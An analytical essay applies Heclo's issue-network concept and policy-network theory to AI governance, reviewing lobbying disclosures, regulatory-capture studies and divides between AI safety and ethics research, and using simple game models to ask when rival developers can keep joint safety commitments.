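# Issue networks in AI governance and their effect on coordinated safety commitments

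## Issue networks, iron triangles and safety commitments

An issue network is a large, open and shifting set of people and organisations who share knowledge of a policy problem, with no one in control. The American political scientist Hugh Heclo introduced the term in *Issue Networks and the Executive Establishment* (1978) to describe how Washington had come to make policy on subjects such as energy, health and welfare. Many groups also shape AI safety policy. Companies that train advanced models write rules for themselves, legislatures and agencies write others, and standards committees, independent evaluators, funders, campaign groups and international bodies all influence the result. Some of the safety commitments under discussion make sense only if several companies or governments keep them together, since a developer that holds back alone may lose ground to one that does not. Whether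 a loose network of this kind helps or hinders such commitments is an open question.

### The iron triangle

Heclo was arguing against an older picture of American government, the iron triangle, in which an executive agency, a congressional committee and an interest group form a small, stable and closed alliance that controls one programme. According to the editor of a later reprint of Heclo's chapter, a repeated exchange holds the alliance together. Members of Congress pass laws that favour the group, officials carry out those laws and receive bigger budgets in return, and the group backs the helpful members with campaign money and other support. In a farm programme, for instance, the committee would approve the subsidy, the department would pay it out, and the growers' association would help to re-elect the committee's members.

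Scholars drew this picture largely from early studies of agriculture, water and public works, where each party had a direct economic stake in a fairly narrow programme. Presidents and their appointees might occasionally try to intervene, but few observers doubted that the triangle could keep outsiders away in the long run. Whatever harm this did to everyone else, it probably made bargains inside the triangle reliable, because the three parties needed one another every budget year and so had good reason to keep their word.

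### Heclo's alternative

Heclo thought the triangle "not so much wrong as it is disastrously incomplete". He argued that observers who looked for the few people in charge missed everyone else, and that nobody could say who controlled much recent national policy, such as policy on abortion, income redistribution, consumer protection or energy. He attributed the change partly to the growth of government and of what people expected from it. Influence had also become looser as more groups took part, and the government's workforce had grown more layered and specialised.

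Heclo's issue network differs from an iron triangle in almost every respect. It has many participants, who come and go and depend on one another to varying degrees, and it is hard to tell where the network ends and its surroundings begin. Its members often care less about material gain than about their intellectual or emotional commitment. In standard political models, actors' positions follow from their interests, so a steel company favours tariffs because it profits from them. Heclo reversed this order for people in networks, who come to treat the issue itself as their interest. *Issue Networks*, an encyclopedia entry by Bland and Abaidoo-Asiedu (2016), describes the actors as "devoted to the issues and not each other".

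According to Heclo, joining an issue network requires only watching, reading about, discussing and trying to act on a particular problem. His examples range from people who attend a local planning hearing to a professor whom the White House phones for a quick opinion. Powerful interest groups also take part, but the real experts in a network are those who know the policy debate in detail, whatever their formal training.

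The most useful part of the chapter for safety commitments is its distinction between four kinds of group. Members of a public share only attention to a subject. Members of an issue network also share knowledge, meaning a common base of information and a common idea of how one comes to know about the subject. Members of a conventional interest organisation share a belief, and members of a coalition share in action. A network may or may not become a coalition or an interest organisation, because "knowledge does not necessarily produce agreement". Two AI researchers can read the same test results, use the same vocabulary of risk and want opposite laws. A joint commitment requires shared action but not strictly shared belief, since rivals can promise the same thing for different reasons, though somebody still has to get them to promise it.

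Heclo described issue networks as a layer over iron triangles, not a replacement for them. The networks made once-predictable politics harder to predict and sometimes spread into the triangles themselves. A small circle of insiders quietly managed social security for a generation before it became controversial. The Army Corps of Engineers, long the textbook case of a closed alliance, was drawn into a fight over the environment. A closed group can therefore still run one programme in a policy field while a wider network argues about the field as a whole.

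### President Carter's energy plan

Heclo's fullest illustration was the energy plan that President Carter announced in April 1977. Environmental Law Reporter's *The National Energy Plan* (1977) described a complicated package of price incentives, mandatory efficiency standards, excise taxes and production increases, which the administration expected to cut the annual growth of energy use to less than two percent. Experts with close ties to conservation-minded networks worked out the initial proposal. They had largely bypassed people concerned with the wider economy, and leading economists and economic journalists noticed when the administration made last-minute amendments. Once Congress took up the plan, attempts to present the debate as a fight between big oil companies and consumers failed. Tax reformers joined in, followed by nuclear power specialists and then civil rights groups interested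 in jobs, each with their own analysis.

These people knew a good deal about energy, but according to Heclo, nobody could quickly turn them into a coalition that would act together, let alone persuade them that they faced the "moral equivalent of war". Carter had described the energy crisis that way, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Energy Update* (1979).

Later events support the word "quickly". A year after presenting the plan, Carter (1978) complained that the country had wasted twelve months. Congress passed the National Energy Act, in the form of five bills, on 15 October 1978, after nearly a year and a half of deliberation (Department of Energy, 1978). The House dropped a series of gasoline tax increases that could have reached 50 cents a gallon within ten years, although Time's *Clean Sweep For Jimmy* reported a suspicion in Washington that the White House had included them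 to give Congress something to reject. In *National Energy Plan Message to the Congress Transmitting the Second Plan*, Carter (1979) said only that the Act had taken up "a number of" his proposals and that much remained to be done.

The plan passed late and in reduced form, but it is less clear that issue networks were the reason. Macmillan's *Energy and Environmental Reform*, a chapter from a history textbook, attributes the trouble to competing demands from energy producers and consumers, which is close to the confrontation that Heclo thought too simple. Both accounts fit the delay, and one case without a comparison is not enough to decide between them.

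### Three advantages and four difficulties

Heclo saw benefits in the new arrangement. It suited a society in which voters cared less about party and more about issues, and in which weakened parties could no longer supply enough capable executives. It also gave a government that intervenes in complicated areas people who understand them. A president can also usually dismiss these specialists without much political damage, since nobody knows for certain how to solve the problems they work on.

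Networks also gave Congress and the executive branch a common language. Reformers had long hoped that disciplined parties would link the two branches, but parties had done so only weakly. Both branches, however, were hiring the same type of specialist. In energy policy, specialists in both branches recognised the same main points of dispute and the same style of argument, whatever they thought about deregulating gas. They still answered to different branches and still disagreed, but they understood what the disagreement was about. Any negotiated text on AI safety would need the same understanding.

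The remaining advantage was that officials have more room to manoeuvre when they face many interest groups instead of one dominant group, because they can split and recombine the groups' support. A secretary of labor must listen to the main union federation, but can also listen to minority groups looking for jobs, local officials and consumers worried about inflation. Heclo's best example is William Coleman, a secretary of transportation who had to decide whether to allow landings by supersonic aircraft. Concorde's supporters and opponents had settled into a set-piece debate, and Coleman gained some freedom by holding public hearings where other people could speak.

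Heclo also saw a problem of democratic legitimacy, however. Appointed officials have only a second-hand mandate, from the president or from Congress, and they move further from ordinary citizens as they move closer to a specialist network. He gave four reasons why networks make democratic politics harder.

Electoral competition works by reducing complicated issues to a few choices that most people can follow. Specialists build their reputations by finding complications in issues that looked simple, and they demand that other specialists do the same.

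Democratic politics aims for a workable consensus, often by trading one issue against another. People in issue networks want the right answer on their own issue and see such trades as a kind of impurity. Heclo illustrated this with an imagined bargain between opponents of abortion and campaigners for nuclear arms control, which would seem unnatural to both groups.

Voters have doubts themselves but expect leaders to sound confident and to claim credit or assign blame. Among issue activists, the followers are the true believers. Their leaders become tentative because claiming credit suggests a shallow grasp of the policy and spreading blame threatens others in the network.

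A vote ends an argument so that people can act, but in an issue network another study can always reopen the question. The largest rewards also go to whoever overturns accepted wisdom.

Heclo added that the public was losing faith in experts generally. In surveys he cited, 28 percent of Americans in 1964 thought that quite a few of the people running the government did not seem to know what they were doing. By 1976 the share was 52 percent. The figures are weak support for a claim about networks, because the Vietnam War and Watergate fell in the same period, and Heclo allowed that many other factors were at work. His account of what specialists gain by prolonging an argument does not depend on the surveys.

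He also observed that a president can eventually buy off the members of an iron triangle by giving them some of the material advantages they want, but that this is much harder with activists who think one policy is right and another wrong.

Heclo was writing about American domestic policy, and he worried about whether citizens could still recognise the government as theirs. He did not ask whether competing companies can make and keep promises to one another, so applying his work to AI developers needs further argument. Their position is in one respect worse than anything he described, because a vote in Congress binds the losers, while no vote binds a company to a voluntary pledge it dislikes. It may be easier in another respect, because AI companies have large and direct material interests and can be offered trades that would not move an activist. But companies that would all gain from joint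 restraint may each gain more by breaking it, an obstacle that belongs more to the theory of cooperation than to the theory of networks.

### Policy communities and the Marsh and Rhodes scale

British writers developed a related vocabulary in which the opposite of an issue network is a policy community, a limited and stable set of interdependent actors who share basic values and bargain regularly. The idea resembles the iron triangle but puts more weight on shared understanding. Richardson (2000) recalls in *Government, Interest Groups and Policy Change* that he and Grant Jordan had argued in the late 1970s that British policy generally changed only when the relevant policy community agreed on the need for change and its direction. Members of such a community also learned what would embarrass the others and avoided it.

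The standard comparison comes from Marsh and Rhodes (1992), *Policy networks in British government*, a collection of case studies on subjects including agriculture, civil nuclear power, smoking and sea defences. They treated the policy community and the issue network as the two ends of a scale. *Organizing Babylon* (Börzel 1998) reports that an earlier version by Rhodes alone had three types in between: professional networks, intergovernmental networks and producer networks. The main criteria are listed below, from the table reprinted in *Model or Metaphor?* (Dowding 1995).

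| Criterion | Policy community | Issue network |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Very few participants, with some groups deliberately shut out | Many participants, drawn from the whole range of affected interests |
| Frequency of contact | Regular, close dealings among all members on everything related to the policy | Contact that rises and falls, with unstable access |
| Consensus | Shared basic values; everyone accepts the outcome as legitimate | Partial agreement and constant conflict |
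| Resources | Every member has something to exchange, and leaders can commit their followers | Some members have little to offer, consultation replaces exchange, and leaders vary in their hold over followers |
| Power | A rough balance, in which all can gain together | Unequal, with one member's gain another's loss |

If the leader of a trade association can commit its members, negotiators can reach an agreement with the industry by bargaining with that one person. In an issue network, a negotiator may be able to promise very little on anyone else's behalf.

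Placing a field on this scale describes it but does not explain what happens there. Dowding argued that the table does not separate causes from effects. Members of a policy community may agree because they have similar economic or professional interests, in which case those interests explain the agreement and the label adds nothing. His example was the privatisation of water in Britain. The water policy community failed to agree on the details, particularly on regulation, and environmental groups and the European Community entered what was now a more confused issue network. With an election approaching, the government then created a National Rivers Authority without seeking consensus, and a policy community formed again around the new institutions. Dowding argued that, in network terms, the study shows only that an issue network replaces a policy community when it breaks down. Explaining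 why the community broke down requires looking at what each actor wants and what resources it can use, such as money, knowledge, legal authority or reputation. Börzel reached a similar verdict three years later, finding no hypotheses that systematically linked the type of network to policy outcomes.

The objection limits what the concept can explain about AI governance. Showing that AI policy resembles an issue network does not explain why a given pledge failed. The pledge may have failed because a single company had the resources to ignore it.

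A closed community is not obviously better than an open network. Heclo feared that open networks would weaken democratic legitimacy, but Marsh and Rhodes made a similar criticism of closed ones, arguing that they had replaced public accountability in Britain with private government. Closed communities also may not stay closed. Richardson described how groups organise to reduce their own uncertainty, which prompts other groups to organise, and the growing number of groups makes policy less predictable for all of them.

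### What counts as a safety commitment

The political scientists discussed so far studied programmes and statutes, so promises among rival firms need their own definition. A coordinated safety commitment is a promise on AI safety that several developers or governments make together, or that each makes on condition that others do. Examples include a joint pledge to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and one company's public promise to delay a model if its competitors delay theirs. A safety policy that a company adopts alone, and would follow whatever its rivals did, is a commitment but not a coordinated one. A law also differs because it binds people who never promised anything, though a pledge can help lead to one.

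Five tests separate the commitments that change what developers do from those that do not.

- Is it agreed? The parties have to accept the same undertaking, and general sympathy for its aim is not enough.
- Is it specific? An outsider should be able to tell from the text who must do what, by when, and what would count as a breach. "We will test our models responsibly" fails this test. A promise to run a named test before every release, and to withhold any model above a stated score, passes it.
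- Does it cover the developers that matter? These are above all the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Ten signatures may be worth little if the one company ahead of the rest has not signed.
- Is it kept? The evidence is what the parties do when compliance costs them something, such as a delayed product.
- Does it last? A commitment has to survive new managers, new governments, stronger competitors and models that its drafters did not foresee. A company that openly withdraws from a pledge, under terms that allow it to, has broken nothing, and the pledge has still failed to last.

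Meeting one of these tests can make another harder to meet. Vague wording makes agreement easier and attracts more signatories, but nobody can then tell whether a signatory has complied. A small group can agree on exact terms more easily than a large one, but it leaves out companies whose conduct matters.

The difficulties Heclo identifies bear on some of these tests more than others. His points about consensus and closure suggest that a network will be slow to agree and quick to reopen what it has agreed. Complexity could help or hurt, since specialists who insist on every qualification can stall a text but can also make it precise. His chapter offers little guidance on coverage and compliance. A federal statute applies to everyone within its terms and is enforced by agencies and courts, so he had no need to ask who had signed.

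## Who shapes AI safety policy and how they are connected

Heclo illustrated issue networks with examples and did not try to measure them. AI policy researchers have since counted lobbyists, public comments, co-authored papers and statements in parliament. Each count covers only part of the field, but together they give a rough idea of whether AI policy has the many participants and unsettled access of an issue network, or whether a small group of companies runs it.

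### Actors and ties

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, includes in the industry AI developers, companies that deploy AI systems, trade associations, cloud companies, and suppliers of tools and hardware. Their interests often conflict, as when a law moves safety duties from a model's developer to the companies that deploy it. Actors outside industry include legislators and their staff, agencies, university researchers, think tanks, advocacy groups, and the foundations that pay for some of this work.

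Money connects many of these actors. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes company-sponsored doctoral programmes, joint grants, and posts that let academics draw a salary from a technology company while publishing under a university's name. It adds that large technology companies sponsor the main conferences on the harms of algorithms, including the one that published the paper.

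People also move between government and industry. Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI company Mistral. A former chairman of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission now has a consulting firm that represents the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, in negotiations over the electricity market. The coalition also connects rivals, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both members. However, it focuses on data centres, and members that agree about electricity may not agree about much else.

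Advisers who work with several developers, and outside evaluators who test several developers' models, would matter more for safety commitments. Such an evaluator could compare how rivals carry out the same promise. But researchers have mostly used lobbying disclosures, comment files and conference proceedings, which do not reliably show these ties.

### Lobbyists and their clients

The best-documented ties are between lobbyists and their clients, because American law requires public reports of lobbying. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched the disclosures filed with the House of Representatives from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres. For each year, they counted everyone who had reported lobbying on any of these at least once.

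| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists who reported work on AI issues | 1,332 | 3,570 |
| Share of all federal lobbyists | 11% | 26% |
| Clients | just over 300 | more than 1,000 |
| Ties between a lobbyist and a client | 1,672 | 6,110 |

Each tie in the last row is one lobbyist working for one client, so a lobbyist with five AI clients counts five times. Dividing ties by lobbyists gives an average of about 1.3 AI clients per lobbyist in 2022 and 1.7 in 2025. As the field grew, AI clients also came to share more lobbyists.

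Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the ties in 2025 and made up 91 of the 100 clients with the most lobbyists. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists who reported work on AI, Microsoft had 63 and Meta 55. The corporate clients came from a wide range of industries. Software and services companies, the largest industry group, accounted for 1,448 of the 5,016 corporate ties. The electric utilities' association, the American Hospital Association and Walmart were among the 31 largest clients.

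AI companies had steadily raised their spending on lobbying but still spent far less than Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta or Microsoft, according to Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025*. The gap may be narrowing. Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) put AI lobbying in 2025 at a record $130 million and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic's lobbying spending both reached new highs in the first quarter of 2026.

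None of these figures measures lobbying on safety. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once, in a filing about hospital billing or farm software, counts as much as one who spent the year on rules for frontier models. The filings make it hard to separate the two. In a *Feeling the Elephant* newsletter post, cainhillier examines one report from the end of 2024, which shows that Microsoft paid a lobbying firm $60,000. The report lists AI in a single entry with cloud computing, supply chains, privacy and government surveillance, and does not show how much time the firm spent on each topic or which legislators heard about it. Searching the filings for "safety" does not help much, because technology companies also lobby on children's online safety.

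The count also misses some activity. A company may have lobbied on data centres but reported it as "energy infrastructure", and the disclosures do not include arguments made to energy regulators.

Tanglis and O'Grady's data do not establish their conclusion that the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. They did not record which side each lobbyist took. By their own account, lobbying on AI was flat from 2020 to 2022, and Congress did not meaningfully regulate AI in those years either.

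### Whether companies have captured policy

If four-fifths of the ties are corporate, the number of participants may matter less. Critics of the industry argue that a few companies already get the rules they want, which political scientists call regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues define capture as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. Under this definition, neither an attempt to influence policy nor a bad law that nobody in industry asked for is enough to count as capture.

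Researchers interviewed experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. They did not invite anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. In each session, experts considered a prepared list of ways companies can influence policy and said which mattered. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and management of the information that reaches policymakers in nine. Influence through the media came up in seven, and officials' deference to high-status companies also came up in seven.

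Most of the experts nevertheless did not believe that companies had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, though many were uneasy about the level of influence. The theory of capture originally described established firms that seek strict rules to keep competitors out. Most of these experts instead feared that industry would get weak rules or none. They also found it hard to say which goals capture would divert AI regulation from, since they named 14 different ones and only preventing harm had wide support.

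Seventeen interviews are too few to settle the question, and they date from 2024, which is old for this subject. Tanglis and O'Grady counted 2,210 AI lobbyists in 2023 and over 3,500 in 2025.

Birhane and colleagues, a group led from Trinity College Dublin with members at Edinburgh, Delft and Carnegie Mellon, take a harsher view and call capture an emergency. They list 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, pressure through markets, evasion of law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. Two members of the team read each of 100 news articles and marked every mechanism they saw. They found 249 instances, along with recurring justifications such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 percent of the articles.

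The choice of articles had a large effect on these results. Of the 100 articles, 75 were Reuters stories from a systematic search around four international events. The researchers had collected the other 25 in a private forum, deliberately choosing articles about capture. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum articles and 3 percent of the Reuters stories, and moves between public office and industry appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent. The University of Edinburgh's public summary, *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, wrongly describes all 100 articles as coverage of the four events.

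The categories also left room for judgement. Before discussing their differences, the two readers marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common in 35. Some of the mechanisms are only things companies say, such as "playing victim", which means complaining in public about unfair rules. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, a complaint is an attempt at influence, and it becomes part of capture only if it makes policy worse. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure the extent of capture. Their list is best used as a guide to what an investigator should look for, and is weak evidence about how often companies succeed.

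A version of the capture argument that is easier to test is that companies could dominate regulators by supplying most of the technical evidence, because they know more about their models than officials do. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in written comments to ten American federal agencies. They kept 2,664 substantial comments out of 13,698 on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

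Businesses cited fewer sources than every other type of commenter except individuals. Universities, government bodies and civil society organisations cited between 2.1 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Trade associations cited 1.7 times as many and drew more on legal and government documents, so firms may be leaving the formal argument to the associations that represent them. This is evidence against only one route to capture. As Tran and colleagues point out, industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress, and a company that can meet policymakers directly has less need to cite sources.

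Thirty-eight commenters, about 5 percent of the total, accounted for 54.8 percent of all the citations commenters made to their own work. This group consisted of 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. If companies controlled the supply of evidence, they should have dominated the group.

### How a common agenda formed in Germany

Discourse network analysis was developed for questions such as whether participants in a debate are arguing about the same thing, which counting them does not show. It turns a public debate into a network, so that researchers can see which problems and solutions speakers connect. Political scientists applied it to the German debate on AI between November 2017 and November 2019, about a year on either side of the government's national AI strategy.

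The researchers collected texts from three venues: a sample of 281 articles from two national newspapers, 356 speeches and other interventions by members of parliament, and 818 comments that interested groups had sent to a government consultation. They marked 1,035 statements about AI in these texts. For each statement, a coder recorded the speaker, the type of actor, which of 21 policy issues the statement concerned, and which of five types of policy instrument it mentioned. If a trade union had told the government to pay for retraining factory workers, for example, the coder would have recorded the union as the actor, labour as the issue, and investment and incentives as the instrument.

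The researchers then drew a network with issues and instruments as its nodes. A line joins an issue to an instrument when a speaker mentions them together, and the line gets thicker each time this happens. They then calculated each node's centrality from the number and strength of its connections, so an issue that speakers repeatedly tie to many instruments is central to the debate. Finally, they compared the three venues and, for the newspapers and parliament, compared the year before the strategy with the year after it.

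Speakers in the newspapers, the consultation and parliament all gave high priority to technology, domestic commerce and education, but they differed more over which policy instruments to use. In the newspapers, the most central instruments were regulation and action by private bodies. In the consultation they were regulation and information or education, and in parliament they were information or education and public investment. The three debates still seemed to become more alike over the two years.

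This is close to Heclo's idea of a network based on shared knowledge, because people can converge on a list of problems and still disagree about all of them. The German researchers also treated convergence as a sign that a policy field was maturing. In mature fields, established actors tend to control how others define the issues. AI policy may therefore look open partly because it is young.

The German evidence has limits. A second coder checked the first one's work, but this did not measure how often two people would code a statement the same way. The 21 issues come from a general public policy codebook that has no category for AI safety, so a warning about dangerous models and a call for faster broadband could both have been coded as technology. The network also links ideas to each other, so it cannot show who was working with whom.

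### Two research communities, few brokers and the role of funders

Two research communities study the harms of AI and might be expected to work together. AI safety researchers concentrate on making advanced systems reliable and controllable, and many worry about human extinction. AI ethics researchers concentrate on present harms such as discrimination. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the distance between the two communities using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They classified the papers by vocabulary and linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse.

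In the resulting network of 4,564 authors, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community. Contact between the two communities relied on very few brokers, people or organisations that connect groups which would otherwise have little contact. (Tran and colleagues use "honest brokers" in their title in a different sense, for experts who widen the choices open to a decision-maker.) About 5 percent of the papers supplied more than 85 percent of the connections between the communities. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one community rose to 89.7 percent.

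The two communities are less divided than the headline figure suggests, because 51 percent of the authors in the network had used the vocabulary of both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, report an even wider gap, but it should also be discounted somewhat. They collected 3,555 papers and had a language model score the 3,536 available in full on how far each engaged with the other community and combined the concerns of both. The scores placed 95.4 percent in a group called "disengagement" and only 59 papers in the group that tries to build bridges. They describe disengagement as deliberate refusal, but a paper that never mentions the other community gets the lowest engagement score even if its subject gave it no reason to mention it. They also found that the communities share concerns about transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance.

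Co-authorship is at best an indirect sign of who cooperates on policy, because two people who never write a paper together can still support the same bill. But the division could affect what a safety commitment contains. Developers that promise to test for "serious harm" have to decide which harms count, and the specialists they might ask disagree. A company could choose the list that is easiest to meet and still cite respectable experts who support it.

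The two communities also compete for money and attention. Some ethics researchers argue that work on unlikely catastrophes takes talent and funding away from people AI is already harming. Much of this criticism concerns effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort will do the most good. Roytburg and Miller say it has heavily influenced AI safety research by presenting the reduction of existential risk as a moral priority. This plausibly explains where many of the field's questions came from, but they did not measure that influence, because their data contain papers and authors but no grants.

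Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for AI research and policy work as a protection against corporate influence. Foundations are an obvious source, but a grant that frees a think tank from company money may leave it dependent on the foundation. If one foundation supports many of the groups that advise governments, their agreement is weaker evidence for their position than it seems. Foundations may also simply choose groups that already share their views. To distinguish influence from selection, researchers would have to match grants to what the recipients said before and after they received them.

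### An open edge around a concentrated core

The evidence does not fit an iron triangle. A closed alliance would not have let the number of clients more than triple in three years, and these studies do not show the steady exchange of favours that holds a triangle together. Industry is also divided. Axios reported in January 2026 that technology companies of different sizes had failed to keep a united position in past policy debates and expected AI to widen the divisions.

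A small number of organisations take part in almost everything, while a much larger group of hospitals, retailers, unions and universities comes and goes. The pure issue network model also fits poorly because participants are very unequal. Anyone can submit a comment or hire a lobbyist, but corporate clients have more than four times as many ties to lobbyists as everyone else combined.

It is less certain who belongs to the core. In lobbying, it would include the Chamber of Commerce, Microsoft and Meta. Civil society organisations are the largest group among the commenters who rely most on their own evidence, and in research a few authors who work across both communities are central. None of these studies checked whether the same organisations appear in all three areas. Having many lobbyists also does not place a company in the core of a network in the strict sense, because core members must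 have close ties with one another, and Microsoft and Meta could each have 60 lobbyists but hardly cooperate.

Control over the models matters more for safety commitments than any of these ties. The American Hospital Association, which had 28 lobbyists who reported work on AI in 2025, can help to stop a bill but cannot delay the release of a frontier model. OpenAI and Anthropic can delay their own releases, although neither was among the 31 largest lobbying clients. A statute on AI may therefore have to pass despite objections from a thousand organisations, while a pledge to hold back dangerous models needs the consent of only a few companies, any of which can make it worthless by refusing.

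## Which patterns of ties support cooperation

A company might refuse to hold back a model even though it would be better off if every developer held back. If it is willing to join but doubts that its rivals will, the developers face a coordination problem, in which all gain by acting alike and none gains by deviating once the others comply. If it hopes to carry on while its rivals hold back, they face a cooperation problem, in which all gain from joint restraint but each gains more by breaking it. Better information can remove doubt, but it does little about cheating unless somebody uses it to penalize cheating. The ties that help with one problem may therefore not help with the other.

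### When developers doubt one another

Suppose six developers are each deciding whether to delay a type of model until good tests for it exist. A developer that delays loses 2, whatever the others do. If all six delay, each also gains 5, for a net gain of 3. If even one goes ahead, those that delayed still lose 2, and the rest neither gain nor lose. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, one in which every developer delays and one in which none does.

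Let *q* be a developer's confidence that any one rival will show restraint, and assume the rivals decide independently. The chance that all five rivals show restraint is *q*⁵, so restraint has an expected payoff of 5*q*⁵ − 2, while carrying on has a payoff of 0. A developer should therefore show restraint only if *q*⁵ is at least 0.4, which requires *q* to be at least about 0.83. With three developers, each has only two rivals, so the condition is *q*² ≥ 0.4 and *q* must be at least about 0.63.

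| Confidence in each rival | Expected payoff from restraint, six developers | Expected payoff from restraint, three developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −1.61 | −0.20 |
| 0.7 | −1.16 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | −0.36 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 2.05 |

A developer that is 80 percent sure of each of five rivals should therefore carry on, even though all six want the same outcome and none plans to cheat.

The assumption of independence matters a good deal here. A developer needs a 40 percent chance that all five of its rivals will show restraint together. If all five would follow a trusted evaluator's announcement, and otherwise carry on, the developer only needs to be 40 percent confident that the evaluator will make the announcement. This is one reason a broker can be so useful. A broker also saves effort, since six developers need 15 ties for every pair to compare plans directly, but only six if each talks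 to the same outsider.

### When breaking a promise pays

Under different payoffs, each developer that restrains adds 1 to the payoff of all six, including itself, but loses 2. If all restrain, each gets 6 − 2 = 4. If one does not restrain, the other five still add 5 to everyone's payoff, so the defector gets 5 and the others get 5 − 2 = 3 each.

If *k* of its rivals show restraint, a developer gets *k* − 1 by doing the same and *k* by defecting. Defecting is therefore better by 1 whatever the others do, and if all six developers reason this way, they all get 0. Confidence in rivals doesn't help, because a developer certain that all five will show restraint still gains by defecting.

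A penalty for defection makes cooperation the better choice if it is greater than 1. It has to be larger if defectors may escape notice. When the chance of detection is one in two, for instance, the penalty must exceed 2. The penalty could be a fine, a lost contract or exclusion from something the developer values.

Repeated play can also sustain restraint without a regulator. Suppose the six developers face this choice every quarter and each restrains until somebody defects, after which nobody restrains again. A defector gets 5 once and then nothing, instead of 4 every quarter. Let δ be the weight a developer gives to the next quarter compared with the current one. Permanent restraint is worth 4/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5 whenever δ is above 0.2, so even a developer that heavily discounts the future can be better off restraining.

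The required δ is low because everyone sees the defection at once. If a defector can go unnoticed for four quarters, it collects 5 in each of them before restraint collapses, and δ must be above about 0.67. Slow detection therefore weakens a promise even when the defector is certain to be caught eventually. The threat is also crude, since one false accusation would end restraint for all six.

### The risk hypothesis

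In *Self-Organizing Policy Networks* (2010), Berardo and Scholz used the difference between these problems to predict which partners organisations choose. They began with a game that puts both problems on one scale. A cooperator gets 1 for every other cooperator and loses *b* for every defector. A defector gets *b* for every cooperator and nothing for the other defectors.

Comparing the two payoffs shows that cooperation is the better choice when the share of other players who cooperate is at least *b*. With five other players, two must cooperate if *b* is 0.3, and four if it is 0.8. If *b* is above 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and defection is best whatever the others do. If *b* is between 0.5 and 1, everyone still gains if all cooperate, but defecting is safer for a player who seriously doubts that the others will. The assurance game among six developers resembles the top of that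 range, because a single refusal spoils restraint for everyone.

Berardo and Scholz's risk hypothesis is that organisations seek different ties as *b* rises. When the risk is low, they want bridging ties, which bring in information from many parts of the network. An organisation can form these by contacting a partner that many others already consult, or one whose contacts it does not yet know. A popular partner can tell each organisation what the others intend to do, which is most of what they need to solve a coordination problem.

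When partners may defect, organisations should prefer bonding ties. The simplest is a reciprocal tie, in which two organisations consult each other and either can retaliate. A stronger form is the closed triangle, in which two of an organisation's partners also have a tie to each other. Each member can then learn about another both directly and through the third, and a member that defects risks two relationships. The drawback of closed groups is redundancy, because each extra tie takes time and brings in little new information.

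### Ten American estuaries

Berardo and Scholz tested the hypothesis on water-policy organisations in ten American estuaries. Towns and agencies there affect one another's water but answer to different authorities. Adopting common standards, which may let them share equipment and staff, is fairly safe, but building a joint treatment plant is riskier because a partner could stop cooperating. The surveys, from 1999 and 2001, asked respondents to name up to three people they had relied on most heavily in the past year. The 1999 data covered 194 organisations. Among the 125 observed in both years, 89 ties survived, 108 disappeared and 146 were new.

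The statistical model treats the two surveys as snapshots of a continuous process. It simulates that process in many steps, and in each step a randomly chosen organisation adds a tie, drops a tie or does nothing, depending on how attractive each possible partner is. The estimated preferences are those that best reproduce the changes between 1999 and 2001. Since the model explains only changes, older ties that a statute had imposed do not count as evidence of what organisations wanted.

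Organisations were more likely to consult partners that many others consulted. Other things being equal, the probability of a tie was about 0.10 if nobody else consulted the partner and 0.37 if eight others did. Reciprocity raised the probability from 0.10 to 0.18. The preference for closed triangles was positive but too weak to distinguish from chance, and there was no sign that organisations sought partners with unfamiliar contacts. Organisations with more trusting partners became more trusting themselves, but trust did not affect which partners they chose.

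Berardo and Scholz expected bridging ties to dominate because these were new policy fields in which the easier problems came first. The result for popular partners fits that expectation, and the result for reciprocity suggests that small two-party projects already carried some risk. But the study had no high-risk estuaries for comparison and never measured *b*. Lubell, Robins and Wang (2014) point out in *Network structure and institutional complexity in an ecology of water management games* that Berardo and Scholz inferred the type of game from the shape of the network, which makes the argument partly circular. A centralised network could mean that coordination problems were common, or only that one agency had the money.

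An earlier study, *Do Networks Solve Collective Action Problems?* (Scholz, Berardo and Kile, 2008), comes closer to examining whether ties produce joint action. It used the same two rounds of surveys but covered 22 estuaries and 508 respondents. It counted how many of seven kinds of joint activity each organisation had taken part in, from sharing information to issuing permits together. Organisations with many contacts, and those that linked otherwise separate groups, took part in more kinds of activity, but there was no such pattern for organisations whose contacts all knew one another.

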